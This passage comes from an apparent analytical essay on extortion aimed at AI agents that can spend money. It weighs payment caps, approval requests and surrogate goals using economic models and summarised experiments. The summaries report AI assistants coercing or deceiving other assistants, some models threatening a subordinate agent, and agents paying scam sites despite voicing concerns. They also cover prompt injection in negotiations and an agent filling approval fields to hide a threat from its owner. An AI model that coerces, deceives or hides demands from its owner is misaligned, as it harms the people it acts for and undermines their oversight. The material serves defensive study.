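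Suppose publication of the files would cost the design firm's owner 15,000 dollars, r is 0.5 and the police never catch anyone. If she dealt with the threatener herself, his best demand would be 5,000 dollars, and she would pay it. He would do worse by asking for 8,000, because she would offer only 3,500 and accept a 28 per cent chance that he publishes the files in anger.

Cartwright and colleagues add a victim who can't afford the ideal ransom. The best demand is then the smaller of the ideal ransom and the most the victim can pay, which is 50 dollars for an agent with a 50 dollar cap. If the threatener demanded 5,000 dollars and the agent offered its full 50, he would be so likely to respond in anger that he would collect only about 25 dollars on average, whereas a demand for 50 would get him all of it.

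Knowing the cap therefore helps the threatener if the threat is still worth making. Without that knowledge, he might ask for 5,000 dollars and get nothing, or ask for 10 and leave 40 uncollected. (What changes when an owner discloses a cap is a question for a later section.)

The simple formula treats a as fixed, but an agent that would refuse half of all demands for 5,000 dollars may be much more willing to pay 50 to keep the files private. In Selten's model the victim always pays a demand that small. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the demand falls to 50 dollars, threatening the capped agent earns an expected 0.9 × 50 − 40 = 5 dollars, so the threatener still makes the threat. The cap in the main example deters him only if the agent pays less than 80 per cent of the time.

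A threatener who contacts many agents with different caps at once must choose how much to demand. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) considers two groups of victims who will pay different amounts, and proves that the best single ransom is exactly the most that one of the groups will pay. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 agents have a cap of 100 dollars a month, the default in Circle's wallets, and the other 100 have a cap of 500. If all are equally likely to pay a demand within their caps, the threatener does better by asking everyone for 100 dollars, which could collect up to 100,000 dollars, than by asking for 500, which could collect only 50,000. If 300 of the agents had the higher cap, he would ask for 500, and the other 700 would receive a demand that they couldn't meet.

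Owners who cap their agents' payments can still be threatened because other owners don't. If one agent in fifty has no cap and holds 5,000 dollars, and the threatener can't tell which one, he can demand 5,000 dollars from all of them. At 10 cents a message, and with one agent in twenty willing to pay, each attempt earns him on average 0.02 × 0.05 × 5,000 − 0.10 = 4.90 dollars, about twice what he would earn by asking everyone for 50. Some owners of capped agents may then suffer the threatened harm. Cartwright and colleagues found the same kind of spillover in ransomware. People who back up their files have little reason to pay, but criminals may attack them anyway because others have no backups. Caps can also help protect uncapped agents, since a cap that most owners adopted would reduce what a threatener could expect from a random agent.

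### Deterrence and loss containment

A cap can reduce the number of threats (deterrence) or reduce what the agent loses when a threat arrives (loss containment). An owner can easily mistake one for the other. If her agent has never lost more than 50 dollars to a threat, the cap is containing her losses, but this doesn't show that it deters anyone. Receiving no threats doesn't show deterrence either, because she may have been lucky.

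The four factors that Murray and colleagues use help to separate deterrence, which reduces the number of attackers or the number of attempts each one makes, from containment, which reduces the damage from each successful attack. A payment cap always limits the money the agent can lose, but it affects the number of attempts only if threateners know about it and find that it makes their threats unprofitable.

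A cap also doesn't reduce the harm that a threatener causes after a refusal. Suppose the design firm's agent receives four threats a year, each with a demand for 5,000 dollars, and would pay half of the demands without a cap. The threatener carries out one in five refused threats, which costs the owner 15,000 dollars each time, so each refusal costs her 3,000 dollars on average.

| Situation | Paid by the agent in a year | Average harm after refusals | Total |
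|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10,000 dollars | 6,000 dollars | 16,000 dollars |
| 50 dollar cap, demands stay at 5,000 | 0 | 12,000 dollars | 12,000 dollars |
| 50 dollar cap, demands fall to 50 | 100 dollars | 6,000 dollars | 6,100 dollars |
| 50 dollar cap, threats stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows a cap that limits the firm's payments but doesn't deter anyone. The owner loses less overall, but refused threats do her twice as much harm as they would without the cap. If the threatener carried out every refused threat, she would lose 60,000 dollars a year with the cap and 40,000 without it. When the demands stay the same, the cap saves her money only if the average harm from a refusal is less than the demand. With this threatener, the average harm is 3,000 dollars and the demand is 5,000, so the cap saves her money.

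Economists who study kidnapping describe the same trade-off. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon (2015), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, write that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, but may have unintended effects on how many hostages die and how long they are held. Fink and Pingle (2014), in *Kidnap insurance and its impact on kidnapping outcomes*, model the opposite of a cap, insurance that helps a family pay. In their model, insurance lets families buy back hostages from kidnappers who are more willing to kill, and a family should insure fully if this doesn't make kidnapping more likely, but only partially if it does. By the same reasoning, an owner who expects her cap to deter threats should set it low, while one who expects threateners never to hear of it may want to leave the agent enough money to settle the worst cases, at the risk that threateners find out about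 the money.

Selten's model also suggests that a cap can make policing more effective. If the victim can pay whatever the kidnapper demands, the kidnapper's expected profit is r/(1 + r) × W − q × X, where q is the chance that the police catch him after a release and X is the penalty if they do. If W is $15,000, r is 0.5 and X is $20,000, the police would have to catch one kidnapper in four to make the crime unprofitable. Iqbal and colleagues point out that better policing also raises the ransom, because the family is more willing to pay when it has a good chance of getting its money back.

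A cap prevents that increase, since the demand can't exceed it. With a 50 dollar cap, the threatener's expected profit in the same model is (1 − q) × 50 − q × 20,000, which is negative if the police catch more than about one in 400. That is a much easier target, even though the model assumes the threatener has no other costs. But someone who sends threats in bulk from another country may run a smaller risk than that, in which case the cap limits the losses but doesn't deter him.

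## How AI models respond when they are threatened

The design firm's break-even cap of 80 dollars was based on a guess that its agent gives in to half of the demands it can meet. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the firm could let the agent spend 800 dollars before a threat that costs 40 dollars to make became profitable. Experiments on language models give some idea of the rate, but it varies a lot with the model, its instructions and what the threatener wants.

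### Yes-or-no decisions about threats

Oesterheld and colleagues collected the most direct evidence. They had GPT-4 draft 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a user, then filtered and corrected the drafts by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about David, a restaurant owner, unless he buys a listing in its business directory. The model being tested acts on David's behalf and must say whether he should give in or ignore the threat. It can't bargain, call the police or consult David.

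They gave each model each scenario 20 times, since its answer may vary, and took the share of "give in" answers as its chance of giving in. This makes a coarse estimate for any one scenario, because a model that gives in ten times could plausibly have a true rate anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent. They also asked again whenever a model declined to answer. An agent that declines to deal with a threat doesn't pay, so leaving out those refusals may make the models look more willing to pay than they would be in use.

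In early runs, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, for example when the threat was to spend 100 dollars on baking pineapple pizzas. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models' training text contains few pointless threats. Even someone who threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread probably has some reason to think the other person would mind.

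An agent that refuses to give in to threats protects its owner even without a spending cap. An agent that gives in to any threat is worse than the formula suggests, because the threatener could skip stealing the design firm's files and make a trivial threat instead, such as sending unwanted pizzas.

Neither kind was useful for the experiment, so the researchers rewrote the instructions. The new version told the models to always give in to highly effective threats and never to harmless, implausible or weak ones, with examples of each. In one example of a threat to obey, a hacker threatens to publish a company's customer data unless it pays 10,000 dollars, which is similar to the design firm's case. One example of a threat to ignore demands 10 billion dollars from someone with an average income, who couldn't pay it.

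The rates in the main experiment therefore depend on these instructions and are weak evidence of how often a model would give in without them. The study also used old models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although it appeared in April 2026.

### Newer models under pressure from other models

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had two AI assistants arrange a meeting for users who wanted different times. When the first assistant was told to negotiate fairly, it got its preferred slot in 2.7 per cent of runs. When it was told to coerce the other assistant and given tools to penalise it, it got that slot in 53.5 per cent. Another 44.7 per cent of the coercion runs ended with no meeting, and fewer than 2 per cent ended with a different time. The experimenters stopped the coercion runs after eight turns instead of twelve, so some of the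 pairs that failed to agree might have done so with more time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target in most of the failures. It tended to offer a compromise, while the assistant pressuring it tended to insist on its full demand. The other two targets were GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4, a smaller open model from Google.

The 53.5 per cent figure measures what happened when an assistant had orders to coerce, whether or not it obeyed, so it is not the chance of giving in to a threat, though it is close to the guess of one half. The two Claude models in the attacking role expressed a threat in only 21 of about 4,460 runs across all the study's tasks, so the figure covers many runs in which nobody threatened anything. When assistants did make threats, they nearly always argued their case as well. A meeting time is also a small concession, and a model that gives way on one might not hand over 5,000 dollars.

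Smith and colleagues found that threats had smaller and less consistent effects when one model had to check another's work, and that the checking model usually pointed out the pressure and disregarded it. Lies worked better than threats. In the scheduling task, an assistant told to deceive got its preferred slot in 69.7 per cent of runs, and only 13.4 per cent of runs ended without a meeting. Someone whose threats fail could therefore try a false invoice, but a payment cap works just as well against that.

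Frightening language may affect AI models less than one would expect. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models that bargained for a user against a difficult counterparty, and counted breaches such as disclosing a social security number that the negotiation didn't require. Urgent language raised the breach rate by one percentage point and appeals to authority didn't change it, and neither result differed clearly from chance. Injection, where the counterparty's message includes text meant to act as an instruction to the model, raised the rate by 16 points. If this carries over to extortion, the dangerous part of a threatening email may be a line that tells the agent what to do. The comparison is loose, though, because urgency is milder pressure than a threat.

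Models can also strongly resist threats. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply, and no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. Deadlines changed the results a great deal. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of those with a deadline, while Claude won all of its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline. Extortion demands usually come with a deadline, so tests without one could mislead an owner about how her agent would respond. Otherwise the game is a poor guide to an office assistant, which doesn't control weapons or compete to win.

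The threat may come from another AI model. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* describes a test in which models managed a subordinate agent that refused a task. Anthropic's models didn't make threats, but all the models from other developers did. The paper also reports that models were more likely to suspect a test when they were the manager, so the results may not show how they would treat a subordinate in ordinary use.

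### Paying when something looks wrong

None of these experiments involves an agent that could spend money, and the closest evidence on such agents concerns fraud. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites that victims and authorities had reported, and sent agents to them with ordinary errands such as renting a car or withdrawing a balance. The payments were simulated. The agents ran on six current models and went through with the payment or disclosure in 11 per cent (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 35 per cent (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of cases, depending on the model.

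One type of scam in the collection resembles extortion. In withdrawal-fee fraud, the site withholds money that supposedly belongs to the user until they pay a fee. Agents paid in 8 to 38 per cent of these cases, depending on the model. One agent noted that the site was charging 200 roubles to release a bonus of 100, and paid anyway.

Agents were much more careful with secrets than with money. They went ahead in 28 per cent of the scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2 per cent of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a wallet. Even after expressing a concern, they proceeded in 328 of 1,433 payment cases, compared with 3 of 360 cases involving secrets. This caution helps because a payment cap doesn't protect passwords, but the tests didn't cover client lists, refunds or contracts.

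Wu and colleagues found that when agents went ahead despite a concern, they usually gave the user's request as their reason, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees or payments to private individuals. Overall, there was no clear link between having an explicit budget and going ahead after a concern. So there is no sign that a budget makes an agent more cautious, and in some cases it may make it less so. An agent with an allowance of 50 dollars could regard a demand for 50 dollars as something its owner has already authorised. The cap would still limit the size of the payment, but payment would become more likely, perhaps rising past the 80 per cent chance at which the cap stops deterring the threatener in the main example.

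For three of the models, Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the request, saying that some websites might be scams and that the agent should check before paying or sharing details. This lowered the share of scams that succeeded by 24 percentage points and the share of errands completed on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed the share of successful scams by only one point. An owner could easily add a similar sentence about threats, though nobody seems to have measured whether it would work.

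### The experiment that is missing

A few searches found no experiment comparing how the same AI agent responds to threats with and without a payment cap. Research on the security of agents that make payments has mostly focused on other dangers. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, groups the dangers under agent integrity, transaction authorisation, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance, with no heading for extortion.

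The experiment looks feasible. Researchers could reuse scenarios like David's, give some agents a wallet with $5,000 and others a wallet with $50, and record what each agent pays. They would also need to record whether a capped agent offers something else, such as a file or a signed contract, and whether it asks its owner for more money.

In the studies by Oesterheld and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, the experimenters decided in advance that a threat or an attempt at coercion would take place. Such designs can estimate how often agents give in, but they can't show whether a cap prevents threats. Testing that is harder, because a person or model in the threatener's role would have to learn what the cap is, give up something to make a threat, and be free to leave the agent alone.

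### How a surrogate goal works

Oesterheld and colleagues gathered their data to test a different defence, the surrogate goal, which is an extra concern that a principal gives to an agent. In the case of Alice, who threatens to spend 100 dollars on hostile advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market, it works like this:

1. Bob looks for an action that would cost Alice as much as the advertisements but do him no harm. He picks Alice burning 100 dollars of her own money.
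2. He makes his agent care about preventing this exactly as much as it cares about preventing the advertisements.
3. Alice can now threaten to burn 100 dollars. The agent is as likely to give in as before, so she loses nothing by switching to the new threat.
4. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she is 100 dollars poorer and Bob's business is unharmed.

Bob wants to get rid of the damage that follows a refusal, not to make his agent concede less often, so he accepts the same chance of losing the market. This is why his agent would leave a market to stop a stranger from burning her own money, even though doing so seems absurd.

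Bob's agent has to care equally about the burning and the advertisements. If it cared less about the burning, Alice would get more by threatening the advertisements, and if it cared more, Bob would lose the market more often than before. Even when it cares equally, Alice has no reason to switch to threatening the burning, so Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could also make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. The risk is that a threatener who doesn't know about or understand the surrogate goal then makes the original threat to an agent that refuses more often.

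Alice also has to believe that the agent has this concern, just as a threatener has to know about a cap. But she has less reason to resist a surrogate goal than a cap, because the surrogate goal leaves her no worse off.

### Getting a model to adopt one

The researchers tried three main ways of giving a language model a surrogate goal.

The simplest method was a prompt that explains surrogate threats, in this case threats to burn money, and gives examples of them, of ordinary threats and of situations with no threat. The second was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on sample answers. GPT-3.5 was trained on 69 of the scenarios and tested on the other 32. In training, the right answer to each threat to burn money was the answer given to the matching ordinary threat.

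The third method, three-step scaffolding, leaves the model unchanged and uses software to send it up to three separate requests. The first asks whether the text contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the second asks the model to translate that threat into the ordinary one that someone would otherwise have made, so that "I'll burn 100 dollars" becomes "I'll spend 100 dollars on advertisements against you". The third asks for a decision and includes only the translated text, so the model can't see that the real threat was to burn money and can't refuse on the grounds that burning money would hurt nobody.

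Each method's score is the average squared difference between a model's chance of giving in to the surrogate threat and its original chance of giving in to the ordinary one. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, three-step scaffolding was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

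An agent that cares about burning money might also act on that concern when nobody is threatening anyone. The researchers tested this with 1,216 further situations, some of them deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire that threatens a house with money inside. The table gives their rough estimates of how much each method changed the models' behaviour.

| Method | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
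|---|---|
| Three-step scaffolding | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, model reasons before answering | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, model answers at once | More than 10 points |

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on unrelated standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores did not fall. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it matched the desired responses nearly as well as fine-tuning and had the smallest side effects.

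Their scenarios were simple, with one threat, an obvious substitute for it and two possible answers. They point out that a real target could respond to hostile advertisements by running friendly ones. It isn't clear what the equivalent response would be when the threat is to burn money.

### Caps and surrogate goals together

A cap limits what the agent can pay, while a surrogate goal changes what the threatener will do if the agent refuses. The difference is largest when the threat is against something the owner herself cares about, such as the design firm's files, because a cap doesn't protect them once someone has made the threat.

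Suppose publishing the files costs the threatener 20 dollars and the owner 15,000 dollars, the threatener carries out every refused threat, and the agent gives in half the time. The surrogate threat is that he will burn 20 dollars. The table shows what each threat costs the owner on average, assuming that making threats costs him so little that a 50 dollar cap doesn't deter him.

| Protection | Paid by the agent | Harm after refusals | Total |
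|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 dollars | 7,500 dollars | 10,000 dollars |
| 50 dollar cap, demand falls to 50 | 25 dollars | 7,500 dollars | 7,525 dollars |
| Surrogate goal, and he uses it | 2,500 dollars | 0 | 2,500 dollars |
| Both | 25 dollars | 0 | 25 dollars |

The last row overstates how well a surrogate goal and a spending cap work together, because it holds only if the threatener settles for what the agent can pay. If he wants 5,000 dollars, he has to approach the owner, who doesn't care whether he burns 20 dollars, so he would go back to threatening to publish the files. A surrogate goal protects the owner only while the agent controls what the threatener wants, and a cap leaves most of the money under the owner's control.

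An approval requirement causes the same problem for payments of any size. The agent would ask the owner for $50 to stop a stranger from burning $20, and she would decline. After a few refusals, threateners would learn that only real threats work.

A surrogate goal could also attract people who had no real threat to make, because anyone can burn 20 dollars but only someone who has the firm's files can publish them. The agent should therefore give in to a surrogate threat only if the threatener could have made the original one. In the experiments, this is usually clear from the scenario, but the firm's agent would have to work it out from an email.

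Threatening to burn one's own money may also carry less legal risk than threatening to publish stolen files. If the legal risk disappeared, a threat would cost 20 dollars to make instead of 40, and the break-even cap would fall from 80 dollars to 40. An owner who added a surrogate goal might then have to lower her cap.

The two tools combine best where the owner leaves a decision to the agent and no cap applies, such as refunds. A customer who wants 1,200 dollars back could threaten to burn as much money as it would cost him to post 50 false reviews. The firm would still lose the refund half the time, but the customer would never post the reviews. For this to work on the demand for 5,000 dollars, the owner would have to give her agent the money and let it pay without asking her, which would undo the cap's protection.

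## How a threat reaches the human who holds the money

The design firm's agent can pay only 50 dollars a day, so someone who knows this has no reason to threaten it. But the firm's owner still has 5,000 dollars, and that person can email her directly. Whether the cap protects her depends on what they can expect from threatening her instead.

### The payoff from threatening the owner

Let D be the sum he demands, h the chance that the human pays it, and s the cost of finding out who she is and getting a message to her. Making the threat still costs him k. If he goes to the owner, his average profit is:

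h × D − k − s

Suppose the extortionist demands 5,000 dollars from the owner, an owner in this position pays one time in ten, and finding and reaching her takes 100 dollars' worth of work. With k at 40 dollars, as before, he can expect to make 0.1 × 5,000 − 40 − 100 = 360 dollars. Threatening the capped agent would lose him 15 dollars on average, so he writes to the owner, who is a fifth as likely to pay but can pay a hundred times as much.

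The threatener breaks even on a demand of this size when h is 140/5,000, or 2.8 per cent, so the owner would have to refuse more than 97 times in 100 to be as poor a target as her agent. He can also adjust the demand. If asking for 1,000 dollars raised h to 0.6, he would earn 460 dollars, more than he gets by asking for 5,000.

Criminologists use the term "displacement" for a criminal's move to another target, and a later section covers how often robbers and kidnappers have done this. *Factors of extortion scenarios* predicts that threateners will pick whoever they judge most vulnerable. If so, a threatener may turn from a capped agent to the firm's owner, and the cap protects the firm's money only to the extent that she would refuse to pay.

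### No agent, an uncapped agent and a capped agent

The cap's benefit depends on what the owner compares it with. The table gives the threatener's average profit if he demands $5,000 and can use the same $40 threat on both the agent and the owner.

| Arrangement | What the threatener does | His average profit |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | Threatens the owner | 360 dollars |
| Agent with 5,000 dollars and no cap | Threatens the agent, then the owner if it refuses | 2,660 dollars |
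| Agent with a 50 dollar cap | Threatens the owner and also takes what the agent can pay | 385 dollars |
| Agent that needs approval for every payment | Sends the threat through the agent | 460 dollars |

The uncapped agent pays the extortionist half the time, which adds 2,500 dollars to his expected return. The other half of the time, he spends 100 dollars to reach the owner and collects 500 from her on average, which adds another 200. With a capped agent, he can expect only 25 dollars more than if the owner had no agent, and a list of approved payees would remove those 25 dollars.

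Capping the agent takes away 2,275 of the threatener's 2,660 dollars. This removes nearly all of the risk that the agent added, but it does not reduce the risk that the owner already ran without one.

### How an approval request can carry the threat

The last row of the table is the exception. When the agent asks the owner to approve the payment, it passes the threat on to her, so the threatener spends nothing to reach her and s falls to zero.

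This matters most for owners who rarely pay. Suppose h is 0.02. The threatener then expects to lose 40 dollars if he writes to the owner directly (0.02 × 5,000 − 40 − 100 = −40), but to gain 60 dollars if the threat reaches her through the agent's request (0.02 × 5,000 − 40 = 60). The agent therefore makes it profitable to threaten an owner he would otherwise have left alone.

With these costs, the request creates new threats only where the expected payment, h × D, is between 40 and 140 dollars. Below 40, the threat loses money by either route, and above 140 he would write to her anyway. The effect on threats sent in bulk could be much larger. Suppose a message costs 10 cents, the demand is 500 dollars and one owner in 200 pays. If agents deliver the messages, the sender earns an average of 2.40 dollars per message. If he has to spend even 3 dollars finding each owner, he loses an average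 of 60 cents per message. Approval requests could therefore bring threats to people whom nobody would otherwise have bothered to find.

In Stripe's Link wallet, a threat could reach the owner through the explanation in each spend request, which is free text. Stripe tells developers to use it to name the item, the seller and the reason for the purchase. This helps prevent mistaken orders, but an agent that honestly gives its reason would pass the threat on to the owner. According to Stripe's *Link CLI*, the guide to the program that agents use to reach the wallet, the request triggers a notification on her phone. She is more likely to read the notification than an email from a stranger.

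The threat reaches the customer even if the payment could never go through. In the May 2026 version of the program, a single request could not exceed 500 dollars, so an agent would have needed ten requests to collect 5,000, but only one to deliver the message. If the customer declines or lets the request expire, the agent can create a new one. The agent also sees whether she declined or let it expire, and if it passes this on, the threatener learns whether she has read his message.

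An agent might refuse to make such a request, but the experiments on how models respond to threats did not measure how often that happens.

### When needing approval strengthens a negotiator

Negotiators often say that they would like to agree but need someone else's permission, and sometimes this gets them a better deal. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes international negotiations as "two-level games", in which a government's negotiator bargains with foreign counterparts while also dealing with the people at home who must approve the result. Putnam's term for the set of agreements those people would approve is the "win-set".

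A small win-set can be an advantage, because the negotiator can truthfully reply, "I could never get it accepted at home". During the Panama Canal talks, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But if the win-set shrinks too far, it no longer overlaps with the other side's and the talks fail.

Putnam also mentions a case much closer to extortion, in which the American and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured exchanging arms for hostages. The talks collapsed as soon as they became public, because the deal then needed the tacit approval of people at home.

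The size of the win-set depends partly on what happens without an agreement. The less the people who must approve would lose from a failure, the fewer deals they will accept. Senators could reject a treaty and go on much as before. This factor works against the design firm, because the owner loses 15,000 dollars if she turns down the demand and the threatener publishes the files. A demand for 5,000 dollars therefore lies well inside her win-set if she trusts him to keep his word.

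An approval requirement strengthens an agent only if the approver is less willing to concede than the agent. Suppose an agent that can pay 5,000 dollars alone would give in half the time. Threatening it is worth 0.5 × 5,000 − 40 = 2,460 dollars. If it must ask an owner who pays one time in ten, that falls to 460 dollars. But if the agent would give in only one time in 100, threatening it is worth 10 dollars when it pays alone and 460 dollars when it can ask the same owner. In early runs, some of the models that Oesterheld and colleagues tested seemed never to give in, and a human approver who sometimes pays would make an agent like that easier to extort.

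*Strategic Ratification*, by Humphreys, finds that an approver can help the negotiator on her side even if she prefers every possible deal to none. Earlier models suggested otherwise because they assumed that the approver compares each proposal only with the status quo. In Humphreys's model, two negotiators take turns making offers, and any deal also needs a third person's approval. If she rejects a deal, bargaining continues, but everyone loses something from the delay. She may turn down a deal that is better than nothing because she expects a better one next time, so the other side improves its offer to avoid the delay. The exceptions arise when the negotiators are very impatient and the thing at stake is hard to divide.

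If the owner declines the first request, the demand might therefore fall from 5,000 dollars to 3,000. The threat would still be profitable, leaving the threatener 260 dollars (0.1 × 3,000 − 40). There is also not always a next round. If the files go out tomorrow night, the owner faces something close to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and Humphreys accepts that the older models may suit that situation. Demands for a client list also fit his exception better than demands for money, since a secret is hard to divide.

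Requiring approval can backfire when the other side doesn't know how strict the approver is. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar, 2001) studies a model in which both negotiators need approval at home. With incomplete information, the constrained negotiator can lose the advantage that Schelling predicted, or do worse, and delay can leave both sides worse off than if neither had needed approval. A threatener who hears "I have to ask my owner" can't tell whether she would pay readily or never pay. He might wait, or he might publish some of the files to hurry her.

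### What decides whether private owners pay

Theories of ransomware suggest that whether a victim pays depends mostly on the size of the demand relative to the loss. In *On the Economics of Ransomware*, an organisation pays if the demand is no higher than the value of the data it expects to lose for good. *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (2020) concludes that a victim should pay if the ransom is not very large compared with the value of the files, and should never pay directly if it is large. As in Selten's model of kidnapping, a threatener who has done his research can therefore choose a demand that a private owner would find worth paying.

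*On the Economics of Ransomware* presents a model in which organisations that expect a low ransom back up their data only as much as they would against ordinary accidents, because paying is cheaper than preparing. If owners of AI agents think the same way, extortionists will meet the least resistance when they demand little.

Actual payment rates are uncertain. Cartwright and colleagues cite estimates for CryptoLocker that range from 2 to 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, the threatener would earn 0.4 × 5,000 − 140 = 1,860 dollars by writing to the design firm's owner. At 2 per cent, he would profit only if an approval request delivered the threat for him. The owner should be less willing to pay than CryptoLocker's victims, because they stood to recover their files and she would get only a stranger's promise not to publish hers. However, private photographs or medical records might matter to her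 far more than locked spreadsheets.

A private owner usually decides alone whether to pay. She suffers the whole harm, pays with her own money and needs nobody else's consent. She may also be too embarrassed to ask anyone for advice.

### What decides whether organisations pay

Organisations have become less willing to pay. Coveware, which helps victims respond to cyber extortion, reports that 23 per cent of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025. The rate was 19 per cent where the criminals had stolen data without encrypting anything, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026 the overall rate had reached a new low and the rate for data theft alone had fallen to 15 per cent.

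The threat to the design firm involves data theft. Coveware attributes the decline to victims' growing worry about what will happen after they pay. In SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining*, the company puts the value of paying to suppress stolen data at "de minimis to zero". It also credits better responses by police, lawyers and security professionals. These are Coveware's own interpretations, and its clients are organisations that sought expert help, so its figures leave out a small firm that panics and pays the same evening.

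Even the lowest of these rates would not protect the design firm. At 15 per cent, the threatener would still expect to make 0.15 × 5,000 − 140 = 610 dollars, since he breaks even at less than a fifth of that rate. Larger victims remain attractive for the same reason. SC Media reports an average payment of 377,000 dollars for the quarter in which 23 per cent paid, which is about 87,000 dollars per victim when those who refused are included.

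An organisation's size seems to matter. According to SC Media, large enterprises were declining to pay, while the mid-sized firms that did pay settled for less. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes criminals who attack many mid-sized companies, generally with lower demands, and get paid more often than average. A threatener who moves from capped agents to their owners might well target mid-sized companies in the same way.

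Inside an organisation, who approves a payment can matter as much as the size of the payment. Suppose a sales director at a company with 200 employees has an AI agent, and someone threatens to publish the director's private messages. If the agent's requests go to the director, he can protect himself with the company's money. He bears the harm of a refusal and almost none of the cost of paying, so he is a worse approver than a private owner. If the requests go to the finance office, the approver has no secrets at stake and must account for the 5,000 dollars. In Putnam's terms, the finance office has the smaller win-set. The threatener can still demand money from the director's own savings, which the company's rules don't cover.

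Requiring several signatures makes paying harder still. *Group bargaining*, by Sethi and Yoo, models two groups that divide a fixed sum, each of which must ratify the result, and finds that a group gets more as the majority it requires rises. In extortion, the effect on h may matter more. If one manager can approve the payment and would do so one time in five, the threatener expects to gain 0.2 × 5,000 − 140 = 860 dollars. If three managers must all agree, each with the same one-in-five chance independently of the others, h falls to 0.8 per cent and the threatener expects to lose 100 dollars. Real managers would discuss the case and influence one another, so the true h would be higher. Putnam observes that the people most affected by an agreement tend to have special influence over its ratification, so three signatures would help less if one of them belonged to the director.

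An organisation can also announce that it never pays. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the American policy on ransom demands from terrorists as an example, and explains that the announcement discourages the government from conceding because it would lose credibility. According to Schelling, staking one's reputation works only if other people can see both the original position and the final outcome, a condition that corporate pledges may not meet. A company that could pay quietly in cryptocurrency risks little by announcing that it won't. Extortionists who insist on secrecy weaken such pledges and also stop the person they threaten from involving colleagues who would have less reason to pay.

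Schelling describes another arrangement that could help, although he has business contracts in mind. He imagines institutions that specialise in buying certain rights and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating, so no one can persuade them that renegotiating a single case would be in their interest. A company could similarly hand decisions about extortion to an outside firm that handles hundreds of cases and has reason to refuse, because paying once would attract more threats to all its clients. The company would also have to give up its own power to pay, or the threatener could bypass the firm and threaten the company directly.

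### Keeping threats away from the owner

An owner who doubts that she would refuse a threat can try to keep it from reaching her. One way is to stay anonymous. The threatener in the main example will spend up to h × D − k, or 460 dollars, to find her, so anonymity stops him only if finding her costs more than that. It can't work against someone who holds her stolen files and has probably read her name in them. It may work against people who send threats to agents in bulk, if her agent doesn't reveal her identity in an email signature, an invoice or a delivery address. Staying anonymous is easier for a private person whose agent buys software than for a design firm that wants customers.

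AI may make owners easier to find. Murray and colleagues estimate that AI increases attackers' reach, but their results suggest that it helps less with gathering information about the victim than with getting into a system, running malicious code and causing damage. The estimates vary a lot within each of these kinds of step.

Another method is to stop the agent from passing on demands. Schelling uses trade talks to show why this can work. If negotiators may discuss only the tariffs on cheese and cars, the other side can't usefully threaten to raise some other tariff, because the negotiators have no authority to take notice of the threat. An owner could restrict her agent's approval requests in the same way. She would see only an order number, an amount and a seller from a list she had already approved, with no field for a message.

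In Link, by contrast, the agent can fill in the item names and descriptions on the approval screen as well as the explanation. It also supplies the seller's name for purchases with a one-time card number, but Link identifies the seller itself for other payment methods. An agent told never to mention threats could still fill in all these fields, and it might ask for 5,000 dollars without explaining why. The owner would not see the threat and might approve the payment as an ordinary expense.

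Screening the requests only restores the threatener's cost of reaching the owner. If she pays one time in 50, his expected gain of 60 dollars becomes an expected loss of 40. If she pays one time in ten, he can write to her directly and still expect to gain 360 dollars. The owner is better protected if her agent reads all her email and messages, because it can then screen direct threats too. The threatener would have to telephone, send a letter or approach her family.

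As with Schelling's unreachable targets, the threatener must also know about the filter before he acts, or he may mistake silence for a refusal. A notice on the firm's website that its agent discards demands unread would help if he believed it. He has some reason to doubt it, since an owner can always look in the discarded mail.

A third method is to send threats to the police or a security team. The reader then has no money to pay with and nothing personal to lose, and the threatener runs a greater risk of arrest. If this raises the chance of the 20,000 dollar penalty from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the penalty costs him 200 dollars on average instead of 20, and k rises from 40 dollars to 220. If the owner would pay one time in 50, he loses money on average even when the threat reaches her for free. If she would pay one time in ten, he still earns an average of 280 dollars when it reaches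 her for free, and 180 when he has to find her himself.

Whichever method the owner chooses, she can still undo it if she wants to pay. The next section covers how quickly she can do so and whether a fixed delay would help.

### What screening costs

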